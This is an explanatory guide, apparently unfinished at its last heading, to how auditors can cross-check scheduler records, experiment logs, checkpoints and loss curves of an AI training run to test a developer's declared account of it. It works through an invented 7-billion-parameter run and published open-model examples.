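# Cross-checking experiment logs, scheduler records and checkpoints of an AI training run

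## What records does a training run leave, and who writes them?

Training a large AI model means running one program for days or weeks on hundreds or thousands of processors. The training program logs its progress, the software that allocates the machines records who used which ones and when, and copies of the partly trained model accumulate in storage. Engineers keep these records to find faults and recover from crashes. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, inspector, reviewer or hired firm, can use them to test whether the organisation that trained the model (the developer) has given a true account of the run.

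Suppose a developer tells a regulator that it trained only a narrow model that completes lines of code for programmers. The regulator worries that some of the computing went into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and a score decides which of them to strengthen, and that the result is an autonomous agent, a system that carries out long tasks without a person approving each action. Visiting the data center will not settle the matter, because a beneficial model and a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Shavit (2023) makes this point in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs, but also lists the share of training done by reinforcement learning among the things a verifier could establish by monitoring the training itself. The proposal requires chip firmware that saves occasional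 snapshots of the model, and a stored transcript of every run. Cross-checking starts with only the records that a developer's systems already write.

### What happens during a run

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and arranged in sequences. Training consists of steps, each of which updates the weights once. In each step, the program reads some sequences, measures the model's prediction error (the loss), works out which way to move each weight to reduce it, and moves the weights. The batch size is the amount of data used in one step, counted in sequences or tokens. The learning rate scales how far a step moves the weights, and the learning-rate schedule is its planned course over the run. The loss curve is a plot of the loss against steps.

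The arithmetic here uses an invented run. The developer declares a model of 7 billion parameters, trained for 250,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. Each step uses 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 tokens, and the whole run uses about 1.05 trillion. The run uses 256 NVIDIA H100 graphics processors (GPUs), with eight in each of 32 machines, or nodes.

Many people share a cluster of nodes, and a program called the scheduler allocates the nodes among them. To start the run, an engineer submits a job to the scheduler's queue. The job is a request for 32 nodes, each with eight graphics processors (GPUs), together with a script to run on them. The scheduler waits until it can allocate all 32 nodes at once, because the GPUs work in lockstep and none can start without the rest. The job then uses 256 GPU-hours every hour. A GPU-hour is one GPU allocated for one hour, whether or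 not it does anything useful.

The training program then reads its settings (model size, batch size, learning-rate schedule, data location) and starts taking training steps. Its throughput is the number of tokens or steps it processes per second. Every step, or every few steps, it sends the loss and some other figures to a tracking service. Every 1,000 steps it writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from which training can resume. The example run writes 250 checkpoints. A checkpoint usually also holds the program's counters and the state of the optimizer, the part of the program that uses measured errors to update the weights and keeps some information from past steps.

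Because jobs fail, reach time limits and lose their nodes to other work, one training run often spans several jobs. This is among the most common reasons why honestly kept records disagree. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes two clusters at Meta, one of 16,000 GPUs and one of 8,000, where no job may run longer than seven days and higher-priority work may take any job's nodes after two hours. If a health check kills a job, the system puts it back in the queue under the same job number, and the program resumes from a saved checkpoint. NVIDIA's *Resiliency* explains that training can also restart within a job that never ended, and the software it describes can save an extra checkpoint just before a time limit.

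### The scheduler record

The scheduler record is the cluster's entry for each job. Slurm, the scheduler on Meta's two clusters, is a well-documented example. According to *Accounting and Resource Limits*, by its developer, SchedMD, Slurm's control program generates the entry and, in the recommended setup, passes it to a second program, which writes it to a database. The training program is not involved in generating or storing the entry.

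SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual for the command that reads these entries, lists more than a hundred fields. An auditor will mostly want the times of submission, start and end, the number and names of the nodes, the user, the command that launched the job, the number of restarts, the energy consumed, and the final state, which separates a job that completed from one that failed, ran out of time, lost a node or gave way to another job. (Slurm also uses the phrase "job step", for a task launched within a job. It has nothing to do with a step of training.)

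By default, the command that retrieves the entries shows only jobs since midnight, and it shows ordinary users only their own jobs. Where several entries share a job number, it shows only the latest. An auditor who accepts a default printout could therefore miss most of a run that restarted ten times, even if no one meant to hide anything. The auditor should ask for every user's jobs over the whole period, including duplicate entries.

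The scheduler doesn't record what a job computed. The user picks the job's name, so a job called "code-completion" could have run any computation.

SchedMD's *sacctmgr*, the manual for the administrative tool, lists seven fields of a job record that can be edited after the job completes. They are mostly comments and labels, and don't include the start time or node list. The manual also describes changing the recorded resources of a finished job, which can include its GPUs, but the original value is then permanently lost. An operator can also use the tool to close orphaned entries. This resets a job's end time to the latest of its submission, eligibility and start times, so a job that ran for days can appear to have lasted no time.

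The tool relies on an ordinary database, and whoever administers it can alter its contents. Sites may also routinely purge old entries (SchedMD gives twelve months as an example) and can choose whether to archive what they delete. Ordinarily, then, the cluster's administrators have power over this record and the research team has very little. That separation is less reassuring at a small company, where the same few people may do both jobs.

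### The experiment log

The experiment log consists of the settings and metrics that the training program reports to a tracker such as Weights & Biases, MLflow or TensorBoard. According to the Weights & Biases documentation, the training script calls a logging function that saves the data in a local folder, then copies it to the company's cloud or the customer's private server. The log can hold the run's settings, the loss, the learning rate and anything else the engineers chose to send. The tracker also automatically records GPU utilization, network activity and the program's console output. If the developer has switched on code saving, it stores the version of the code too, including uncommitted changes.

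A figure missing from the log proves little, because the program may not record it by default. AMD's *Logging and experiment tracking* gives the TensorBoard defaults for a trainer built on Megatron, a widely used training library from NVIDIA. Of three figures an auditor would want, the trainer logs the learning rate by default but not the batch size or the number of GPUs.

The logged step numbers may also differ from the number of training updates. Unless the program supplies its own count, Weights & Biases adds one to its step counter with each call to the logging function. With this default, a program that logs every tenth update would show the example run's 250,000 updates as 25,000 steps.

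Exports can also be incomplete. According to Weights & Biases' *Export data*, a standard request for a run's history returns a sample of 500 points, and the user has to request the full history separately. In the example run, that is one step in every 500, so a stretch of 1,000 abnormal steps would leave about two points on the chart.

Of the three main records, the experiment log is the easiest for the developer's own staff to change. Weights & Biases gives examples of updating a finished run's settings and summary figures and deleting its files, and its *How do I update run config, tags, and notes* shows how to change names and labels. The step-by-step history is harder to change because the logging function can write only to the current or next step, although Weights & Biases also offers a rewind feature for overwriting earlier steps. MLflow also allows changes to a run's status and end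 time, through a request documented in Databricks' *Update*. People have innocent reasons for such edits, such as correcting a mislabeled experiment, but an auditor should treat the experiment log as a statement by the developer and confirm it with other sources.

### The checkpoints

The training program also writes the checkpoints, usually to storage that remains available after the job ends. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing*, which documents a current version of the Megatron software, lists their contents as the weights and optimizer state, the number of steps so far, the number of sequences consumed, the position in the learning-rate schedule, and a file with the complete settings of the run. In a simpler example, *Train state* from Harvard's Kempner Institute, a small file beside the weights holds the step, the tokens seen so far, the state of the random-number generators and, if the team uses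 the Weights & Biases tracker, the identifier of the matching run. An auditor can use that identifier to find the log that should agree with the checkpoint.

In the example run the checkpoint from step 100,000 should contain a count of 102.4 million sequences, or about 419 billion tokens.

Anyone with write access to the storage, ordinarily the research team and the storage administrators, can delete or replace a checkpoint. The step counter is easier to falsify than the weights, because it is one number in a small file and the weights are billions of numbers produced by a long computation. An auditor can also test the weights, though not a line in a log, by re-execution, which means rerunning a sampled stretch of the training from one checkpoint and comparing the result with the next checkpoint.

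### Secondary records

Other systems record parts of a training run as a side effect of their normal operation. Storage systems can log when each file arrived and how large it was, so checkpoints can have dates that the training program did not write. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider's invoices record the hours. According to SchedMD, Slurm's database stores the identifier, type, start time and end time of each rented machine, which can be compared with those invoices.

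In the Meta clusters that Kokolis and colleagues describe, network traffic is informative because one network carries scheduling and storage traffic and another carries the data that GPUs exchange during training. Traffic on the first should jump when a checkpoint is written to storage, and traffic on the second should follow a regular pattern while training steps are running. The clusters also run health checks on every node every five minutes, and the results are another record of which machines were in service.

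Power draw is the measurement most likely to be recorded by two separate systems. The tracker samples it from inside the training job, along with each GPU's utilization and temperature, every 15 seconds by default according to Weights & Biases' *System metrics*. Weights & Biases also explains how to turn this off. Operators can collect power readings with their own monitoring software. AMD's *Metrics Available* describes a system that records the power draw of each AMD GPU and links the readings to particular scheduler jobs. Slurm can also report each job's total energy use, but SchedMD cautions that this figure is accurate only if the job had its nodes to itself.

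### Why compare them

None of these records would convince a sceptic on its own. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that claims about how a model was made are rarely cryptographically bound to the model they describe. A developer can therefore hand over a genuine log that belongs to a different model. Tan and colleagues propose that developers sign the run's start and end times, a checksum of its logs and a digital fingerprint of the resulting model as one package. Few auditors can expect to find such a package, so they have to compare the records with one another instead.

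Cross-checking works because the records describe the same events. If the experiment log puts step 100,000 at 3 a.m. on a Tuesday, the scheduler record should show a job holding 32 nodes at that time, a checkpoint should have reached storage soon afterwards, and 256 GPUs should have been drawing power. Someone giving a false account would have to make all of these records agree, which gets harder as more of them are independent. Records are independent when different processes write them and different people control them, so that changing one does not change the other.

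The auditor can also start from the computing the cluster did and work back to the declaration. Reinforcement learning that never appeared in any experiment log still needed nodes. Compute accounting subtracts the computing that declared work explains from all the computing the cluster did, and the remainder is called unexplained compute. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. To convert GPU-hours to FLOP, the auditor needs the chip's peak speed and the model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of that peak used for operations the model requires, not counting repeated ones.

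The quantities that link the main records are few:

| Quantity | Experiment log | Scheduler record | Checkpoints | Example run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Step number beside each metric | None | Step counter | 250,000 |
| Tokens | Logged directly, or steps × batch size | None | Tokens seen, or sequences consumed | About 1.05 trillion tokens (256 million sequences) |
| Time | Time of each entry | Start, end and duration of each job | Date of each file | Depends on throughput |
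| Nodes and GPUs | GPU count, if the program logs it | Number and names of nodes | Only indirectly, through the saved settings | 32 nodes, 256 GPUs |
| Learning rate | Value at each logged step | None | Position in the schedule | Set by the declared schedule |
| Energy | Power of each GPU, in watts | Energy per job, in joules | None | Depends on duration and load |

The scheduler record doesn't include steps or tokens. An auditor can check the experiment log's counts against those in the checkpoints, but the same program writes both. To compare them with the scheduler record, which the cluster's own software writes, the auditor has to use throughput to convert steps into hours.

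## Do the steps, tokens and checkpoints add up?

Before converting anything into hours, an auditor can check whether the counts fit. Steps, tokens and checkpoints follow from one another by multiplication and division, so most of this work needs only a calculator. There are five tests:

| Test | Records compared | Example run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps × batch size × sequence length = tokens | Experiment log, declaration | 1.049 trillion tokens |
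| Steps ÷ saving interval = checkpoints | Experiment log, checkpoint folder | 250, or 251 with the initial, untrained copy |
| Counters inside a checkpoint = its name = the log | Checkpoint contents, file names, experiment log | At step 100,000, 102.4 million sequences |
| Parameters × bytes per parameter = file size | Declaration, checkpoint files, storage logs | 84 GB each, about 21 TB in all |
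| Time of writing = time of the logged step | Storage logs, experiment log | Files in step order, each soon after its step |

The file size and timestamp tests are the most useful because they can use storage logs, which the training program does not write.

### Steps and tokens

If every step uses the same number of sequences, all of the same length, the token total is the number of steps times the sequences per step times the sequence length. For the example run, that is exactly 1,048,576,000,000 tokens. If its developer had declared 1.2 trillion, the auditor would have reason to ask about the difference, which is equivalent to about 36,000 steps.

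Exact figures should agree to within one step. Training programs often calculate the number of steps from a token target. Marin's *Train an LM*, a tutorial from an open project that publishes its training code and logs, sets a target of 28.8 billion tokens in batches of 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens. That comes to 54,931.6 steps, which the program rounds down, leaving 335,872 tokens (less than one batch) unused.

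Announced totals are much less exact. Ai2's *OLMo*, a non-profit research institute's code page for its family of open models, gives 4 trillion tokens for the first training stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but the name of that stage's last checkpoint gives 3,896 billion. The difference is ordinary rounding, yet it amounts to 104 billion tokens, or nearly 25,000 steps of that run. An auditor should ask for the exact step count, since a rounded total can leave a good deal of training unaccounted for.

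The Pythia models are a good case for practising this check. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 language models trained for research, with public data and checkpoints. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens. EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, the information page for the smallest model, gives 143,000 steps. Multiplying these gives 299,892,736,000 tokens, which exactly matches the published total.

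Even so, the paper gives two sizes for the full training dataset, 300 billion tokens in one place and 334 billion in another. The larger figure is probably right, because Biderman and colleagues also warn that the models may not have seen all of the data. The smaller figure looks like the number of tokens used in training, given by mistake as the dataset size. An auditor working out how far through the data a run got would calculate about 90% of one pass with the larger figure and almost exactly one pass with the smaller.

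#### Settings that change the sum

Gradient accumulation lets a training run use a batch too large for the GPUs' memory. The GPUs process the batch in several portions and add up the gradients before updating the weights. In the example run, 256 GPUs share 1,024 sequences, so each has four. If a GPU can hold only one sequence at a time, every step takes four passes, and a program that counts passes as steps will log 1,000,000 steps for a run that updated its weights 250,000 times. The auditor should check that sequences per pass × passes per step × copies of the model equals the declared batch size.

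Sometimes the name of a run is enough for this. The run name in ArchSpace-Collection's *OLMo 3 3B Baseline* includes "g256-m1-ga1-tp2", "dp256" and "512npu". These appear to mean a batch of 256 sequences, one sequence per pass, one pass per step, and 256 copies of the model, each split across two processors. The numbers add up, since 1 × 1 × 256 gives the batch size and 2 × 256 gives the 512 processors.

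Batch size can also change during a run. Some developers start with small batches and raise them in a planned ramp, and others adjust to the machines they can get. The auditor then has to multiply each stretch separately and add the results. Marin documents a good example in its retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model, which used sequences of 4,096 tokens throughout:

| Steps | Sequences per step | Tokens by multiplication | Marin's figure |
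|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18,500 | 8,192 | 0.621 trillion | |
| 18,500 to 21,010 | 7,680 | 0.079 trillion | |
| 21,010 to 80,000 | 8,192 | 1.979 trillion | 2.679 trillion since step 0 |
| 80,000 to 160,000 | 8,192 | 2.684 trillion | 2.684 trillion |
| 160,000 to 192,000 | 8,192 | 1.074 trillion | 1.074 trillion |
| Whole run | | 6.437 trillion | 6.437 trillion |

The batch shrank because the project lost one of its four groups of processors, and 8,192 is not divisible by three. An auditor who missed the change would calculate a total of 6.442 trillion tokens, which is too high by about 157 steps' worth. The auditor can also check the cause against the cluster's records, which should show a quarter of the machines leaving the job at step 18,500.

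Marin's retrospective lists roughly 0.02 trillion tokens for a period of repair attempts from step 80,000 to about 82,000, but 2,000 steps at the usual batch size would use 0.067 trillion, more than three times as much. The project labels both the end step and the token count approximate, and leaves this period out of the total because it discarded the work. A regulator tallying all the computing would still want the correct number.

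Many developers also train in stages, each with its own settings. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on Ai2's next family of models, lists three for the 7-billion-parameter version: 5.93 trillion tokens of general text, 100 billion of selected material, and 50 billion of long documents. A later paper on the released checkpoints, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), gives their step numbers, which can be checked against these totals. The first stage ends at step 1,413,814, which at 512 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step comes to 5.930 trillion tokens. The long-document stage ends at step 11,921, which at 64 sequences of 65,536 tokens per step comes to 50.0 billion. Both match the declared totals.

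The middle stage used batches half as large as those in the first stage, so 100 billion tokens needed 47,684 steps. An auditor who used the first stage's batch size would calculate 200 billion tokens and suspect a false declaration. The step counter also restarts with each stage, so the model has three different checkpoints from "step 1,000".

Plans can also change. *Olmo 3* reports that the learning-rate schedule for the 32-billion-parameter version was designed for 5.93 trillion tokens, but the developer cut it short at 5.5 trillion. The roughly 51,000 steps that seem to be missing when compared with the original plan were therefore never run.

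The multiplication does not work for reinforcement learning, which matters for an auditor trying to detect it. The model generates the text it learns from, so lengths vary, and the training program may discard some of the text. In one set of experiments in *Olmo 3*, the program discarded attempts that carried no learning signal and kept sampling new ones until it had a full batch. Steps × batch size therefore leaves out the discarded attempts, which also used computing power.

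### Counting the checkpoints

Dividing the number of steps by the saving interval gives the expected number of checkpoints, but few real runs match it exactly. Pythia trained for 143,000 steps and saved every 1,000, which makes 143 checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues report 154, because they also saved the untrained model and ten early copies at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512. The paper gives 144 evenly spaced checkpoints and EleutherAI's page gives 143, because only the paper includes the untrained model in that series. The example run's count can likewise be 250 or 251, depending on whether the untrained model is included.

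Deletion rules make a much larger difference, since full checkpoints take up a lot of storage. For an earlier 8-billion-parameter model, Marin kept one checkpoint every 20,000 steps and saved others far more often, deleting them as newer ones arrived. Under that rule, the example run would leave 12 regular checkpoints and the final one, so an auditor who counted files would find 13 where the log implies 250. If the operator keeps storage logs, they should still show 250 arrivals and 237 deletions, and the auditor should count the arrivals instead of the files.

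The last interval between checkpoints is usually irregular. The first stage of Olmo 3 7B, for example, ended 814 steps after the last multiple of 1,000. Developers can also be vague about their intervals. Ai2 promises on its code page to provide OLMo 2 checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, but it told a user called Neelectric in a public reply that it had no strict rule requiring such intervals. The settings saved with the run are a better source than either statement.

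A different checkpoint interval can be informative. Ai2 saved the weights every 20 steps during the reinforcement learning of a small model, *OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct*. An auditor who finds a folder of closely spaced checkpoints with low step numbers, beside a run that supposedly saved every 1,000 steps, has good reason to ask what they are. The checkpoints may just be from a short experiment or a test of the saving code.

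### Names and counters

A checkpoint's file name can be wrong, so the auditor should open the file and compare the counters inside with the name and the log. If the counter in the example run's file for step 100,000 reads 122.9 million sequences instead of 102.4 million, the file came from step 120,000 or from another run.

Open projects make the comparison easy. Marin links its 32-billion-parameter model to the public experiment logs, and its charts include a running token total, separate from the step number. For Pythia, a reader can use the data position to find the actual training text, because Biderman and colleagues published tools that reconstruct every batch.

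OLMo 2 checkpoint names include both a step count and a token count, so a reader can check one against the other. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the last checkpoint from the first stage of training is labeled with step 596,057 and 5,001 billion tokens. Dividing tokens by steps gives 8.39 million tokens per step, which is consistent with a batch of 8,388,608 tokens and a total rounded up to the next billion.

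The same division reveals a probable error on Ai2's page. In its second stage, the 13-billion-parameter model went through three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion, and the page gives step 11,931 as the end of all four. That fits the shorter runs, but at the same batch size the longer run would need about 35,800 steps. Either its batches were three times as large or, more probably, someone copied a line and changed only the token figure. The page links to each run's training settings and experiment log, which would show which explanation is right.

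Slips like this are common in honest work. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* lists GPT-2 checkpoints at steps 12,000, 15,000 and 20,000 twice each and out of order. Neelectric noticed that some early OLMo 2 checkpoints lacked the label for their training stage, and Ai2 agreed to add it. An inconsistency is therefore a reason to check a second record before accusing anyone.

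Some final models have no step counter because no single training step produced them. For example, Ai2 trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 three times from the same checkpoint, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the three sets of weights. An auditor who has all three sets can repeat the averaging and compare every weight with the final model's, which is a far stronger test than reading a step number.

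### File sizes

A checkpoint from which training can resume usually needs at least 12 bytes per parameter. Four hold the weight at full precision (the master weight). Adam, the most common family of optimizers, uses the other eight for two four-byte running averages, one of the recent error signals and one of their squares. For the example run, 7 billion parameters × 12 bytes is 84 GB per checkpoint, so 250 checkpoints take 21 TB. If the program also stores the two-byte copy of the weights that it uses for most calculations, each checkpoint grows to 98 GB. The auditor needs to know the storage format before drawing conclusions from a difference of that size.

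The list of files in a checkpoint shows which of these parts to expect. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints* describes complete training checkpoints, with weights, optimizer state and settings, for all 154 saved steps. Public releases more often contain only the weights. Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-13B* takes up 54.9 GB, or 13.7 billion parameters at four bytes each, which is close to the advertised 13 billion. A resumable checkpoint of the same model would need about 165 GB, so this release does not include the optimizer state.

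An auditor who knows what a file contains can often account for its size very closely. The weights file of *pythia-1.4b-v0*, an early version of one of EleutherAI's Pythia models, is 2.93 GB. The model's 1,414,647,808 parameters take up 2.83 GB at two bytes each, which leaves 0.1 GB unexplained. The file also contains some one-byte data, which could be tables marking which tokens may attend to which others. The model has 24 layers and reads up to 2,048 tokens at once, so one table per layer, each with 2,048 × 2,048 one-byte entries, would add 0.1007 GB and bring the total to 2.93 GB.

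The same tables probably explain a discrepancy on the smallest model's page. EleutherAI gives 70,426,624 parameters in the text, but the automatic summary of the files shows 95.6 million. Six layers of such tables add 25.2 million entries, which matches the difference. Without this explanation, an auditor would think the model was about a third larger than declared.

In the example run, the developer declared 250 files of 84 GB each. If the storage logs showed 270, there would be 1.68 TB to account for. The extra files could be repeated saves after a crash, or they could come from 20,000 undeclared steps. But a file's size does not depend on the values in it, so a file of random numbers would pass this test as easily as a trained model.

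### File times

A checkpoint normally appears some time after its logged step, because 84 GB takes time to write and many programs write it in the background while training continues. This delay should be roughly the same for every file, so if the log shows that steps 100,000 to 101,000 took twice as long as the previous thousand, the time between the files should double too. A file that appeared before its step began cannot have come from that step unless the clocks were out of sync. If most of the 250 files are dated the same afternoon, someone copied or created them after the run.

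For this test, the auditor needs the logs of the original storage system, since public listings are not a reliable substitute. The page for Ai2's *OLMo-2-1124-13B*, a second-stage checkpoint, gives the date each file was uploaded to the website, except for one file, which has the date its settings were later changed. Moving files between storage systems inside a company can also replace the original dates.

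### Training that leaves no gap

These tests are good at catching an account that someone altered in only one place. Removing a stretch of training from the log leaves checkpoints with no matching steps, or a data position that jumps. A substituted checkpoint has its own counters, which may not match the log. A change to the recorded batch size conflicts with the token total, the data position and perhaps the number of machines.

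These checks are much less able to detect training that branched off from the declared run. Marin's model again shows why. At step 160,000 the project began a final phase of 32,000 steps, found test questions in the training data and a fault in the shuffling, and restarted the phase from step 160,000. The abandoned attempt used 1.074 trillion tokens. Every sum for the published model balances without those tokens because the replacement phase has the same step numbers. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes the work as about 6.4 trillion tokens, which is right for the finished model, but the processors handled at least 7.5 trillion.

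Marin disclosed the abandoned branch. A developer that didn't disclose one could still show an auditor a complete series of steps, tokens and checkpoints. So could a developer that ran reinforcement learning from the example run's last checkpoint and saved the results elsewhere. Of the five tests, only those that use storage logs have much chance of revealing that extra training, and only if the logs cover all of the storage, not just the folder the developer hands over.

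Counts that match perfectly do not prove that the declared training took place. Anyone can calculate every expected counter and token total from the declared batch size, sequence length, number of steps and saving interval, without using a GPU. No formula, however, gives the exact loss at each step in advance.

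## Does the loss curve fit the declared learning rate and batch size?

Even so, a run's settings restrict what its loss curve can look like. The learning-rate schedule affects the curve's overall shape, and the batch size affects how much the loss jitters from step to step. The learning rate also limits how far the weights can move between checkpoints. An auditor can check all three against the declared settings. These tests are fairly blunt and work best at detecting logs or checkpoints from a run with quite different settings.

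Suppose the developer of the example run declares a learning rate that climbs from zero to 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps (the warmup), stays there until step 200,000, and then falls in a straight line to zero at step 250,000. The developer also declares AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This shrinking is called weight decay, and its declared setting is 0.1. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes AdamW as the standard optimizer for training language models.

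### Why settings leave marks

The program calculates a gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, from a batch of 1,024 sequences. The batch is only a sample of the data, and another 1,024 sequences would have given a slightly different gradient. The weights therefore move towards lower loss with some random error in each step. A high learning rate makes these errors larger and keeps the loss a little above what the model could otherwise reach. When the learning rate drops, the errors shrink and the loss falls.

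Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give a simple formula for this in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. The expected loss is roughly what training without noise would have reached, plus an amount proportional to the current learning rate times the noise in the gradient. They measured the noise in small models trained on generated images and fitted a single constant. They could then predict the loss curves under several other schedules, using the curves of runs with a constant learning rate as a baseline.

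### The late fall in loss

A more detailed formula comes from Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*. It gives the loss at any step t after the warmup:

L(t) = L₀ + A × (S₁(t) + S_W)^(−α) − LD(t)

L₀ is the loss that further training would approach but never reach. S₁(t) is the sum of the learning rates of all steps since the warmup, and S_W is the same sum for the warmup. Together they measure training progress, so a step at half the learning rate counts half as much. A and α determine how far the loss is above L₀ and how quickly it approaches L₀.

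LD(t) is the extra fall that comes from lowering the learning rate:

LD(t) = B × the sum, over every step k up to t, of (η_(k−1) − η_k) × G_k(t)

G_k(t) = 1 − (C × η_k^(−γ) × S_k(t) + 1)^(−β)

Here η_k is the learning rate at step k, so each bracket in the sum is the size of one cut. B converts the size of a cut into a change in loss. G_k(t) is the share of a cut's benefit that the run has gained by step t. It starts near zero and approaches one as S_k(t), the sum of the learning rates since the cut, grows. C, β and γ determine how quickly this happens. A run therefore doesn't get the full benefit of cuts made just before it ends.

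In the example run, the warmup adds 0.3 to the sum of learning rates, the flat stretch adds 59.4, and the decay adds 7.5. The decay takes up a fifth of the steps but contributes only 11% of the sum. Without the LD term, the predicted loss curve would flatten over those 50,000 steps because the learning rate is falling. The LD term makes the curve bend downwards instead, and an auditor should look for this bend.

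In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments, cutting the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00009 eventually lowered the loss by about 0.09, compared with a constant-rate run at the same sum of learning rates. The benefit was roughly proportional to the cut, so a cut from 0.0003 to zero might lower the loss by up to 0.13. These numbers depend on the model and batch size, so they are only a guide for the example run.

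#### How accurate the formula is

The formula has seven constants to fit (L₀, A, B, C, α, β and γ), but because it uses whole curves, at most three training runs are enough. Luo and colleagues used one run of 24,000 steps at a constant learning rate, one of the same length with a smooth cosine-shaped decline, and one of 16,000 steps with a single sudden cut. They then predicted the curves of runs with other schedules, some of them three times as long:

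| Model size (parameters) | Average error in the loss | Worst error, as a share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0039 | 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.0038 | 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.0053 | 0.70% |

These errors are small. Changing only the random seed moved the smallest model's loss by about 0.001. If an expected fall in loss of even 0.05 did not appear, the discrepancy would be around ten times the average error.

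The formula also worked for a model of 1 billion parameters, and it closely fitted the published curve of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The OLMo result is weaker evidence, because Luo and colleagues fitted the formula's constants to that same curve. They report that the formula is less accurate in long runs and at high learning rates. The example run is about twice as long as their longest test, and its model has seven times as many parameters as the largest one they trained themselves.

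#### What the auditor needs

To predict the size of the late fall in loss, the auditor needs at least two complete curves from runs with the same model, data and batch size, and known schedules. Few developers will have trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times just to compare schedules. The declared run can't replace those extra runs, because its learning rate never dropped before step 200,000 and the curve up to that point contains no information about B, C, β or γ.

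The auditor can still run a weaker version of the test by fitting L₀, A and α to the flat stretch, extending the curve to step 250,000, and checking that the real losses end up clearly below it. It is best if the auditor measures the losses by running the checkpoints on a fixed set of texts kept out of training. Luo and colleagues also mostly used losses on such texts. Running the checkpoints takes far less computing than training, and the results come from the weights instead of the developer's log.

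#### When the fall is missing

If the developer says that the run stopped at its planned end but the loss curve never bends, the developer may have cut the run short, as Ai2 did with its 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, or moved the learning-rate decay into a separate stage. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues, 2025) notes that large projects often use a separate decay stage and switch to higher-quality data at the same time. In either case, the developer should be able to produce the settings and the log for whatever came next. If it can't, the auditor has to consider that training continued in an undeclared stage, which could include reinforcement learning.

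A late fall in the loss doesn't prove that the learning rate fell, because a switch to text that is easier to predict also lowers the logged loss at once. Measuring every checkpoint on the same texts removes much of this ambiguity, but not all, because better data can also improve the model.

New optimizers are another problem. *Puro-2B* (2026) applies the multi-power law to a small language model trained with Muon, an optimizer that updates each matrix of weights as a whole. The set learning rate was a poor guide to the effective learning rate, which is how strongly the updates changed the weights. In an ordinary Muon run, the effective rate dropped steeply early on, so it had less room to fall at the end. An auditor expecting the AdamW pattern could wrongly suspect such a run.

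Nor does the formula apply to a reinforcement-learning stage, where a score takes the place of the prediction error.

### Using a small model as the reference

A developer that can't supply several full-size loss curves may still be able to supply small ones. Qiu and colleagues took the loss curves of models of different sizes, subtracted the estimated floor, and rescaled each curve so that its length and final value were one. The rescaled curves nearly coincided, an effect they call scaling collapse. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves differed less between model sizes than between random seeds, in some cases for the last half of training. The common curve was different for each learning rate schedule.

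Their transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had only 10 to 80 million parameters. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. They report that, for the effect to appear, two runs must have the same learning-rate schedule shape, number of training tokens per parameter, and AdamW timescale. The timescale is 1 ÷ (learning rate × weight decay × number of steps), which is roughly the fraction of the run over which the optimizer averages its updates.

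The example run has about 150 tokens per parameter and a timescale of 1 ÷ (0.0003 × 0.1 × 250,000), or 0.13. As a reference, the auditor could train a 100-million-parameter model on 15 billion tokens with the same timescale and schedule shape. The model and dataset would each be 70 times smaller, so the reference would need about 1/4,900 of the computing, which makes it a much more realistic request than two more full-size runs. Bergsma and colleagues got good predictions for a 3.3-billion-parameter model from a formula fitted to 111-million-parameter models, which needed about a thousandth of the computing.

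Besides a missing late fall, the comparison can reveal an overstated token count. Loss drops earlier and then stays flat for longer in runs with more tokens per parameter, so the curve from a run with far fewer tokens than declared should have the wrong shape.

Comparing loss curves can also show when a problem began. When Bergsma and colleagues trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model, its smoothed loss curve rose visibly only after 90% of training. But it had begun to diverge from the curve of their 500-million-parameter model at about 60%, when a job restarted on a different allocation of machines. The cause was a numerical fault that appeared only when the program split batches into portions of certain sizes. An auditor who finds such a divergence should check the scheduler record for that date before suspecting anything worse.

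The method depends on adjusting learning rates and initial weights to the size of each model, which both teams did by following a set of published rules. When Qiu and colleagues used the same learning rate for every size, the curves no longer coincided. Bergsma and colleagues report that the Llama 2 models' curves don't coincide either, because the models differ in timescale and tokens per parameter. If the developer didn't follow such rules, a mismatch with a small model means very little.

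The loss curves of honest runs can also diverge late in training. In their runs with the most data per parameter, Bergsma and colleagues saw the larger models' loss fall faster than expected on the training data but as expected on other text. A change in the data mixture would have to appear in the small run as well, at the same fraction of training. The method extends beyond language models. *Abra* (2026) reports that the curves of six image-generating models of different sizes matched to within the noise after the first 15% of training.

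### Batch size and jitter

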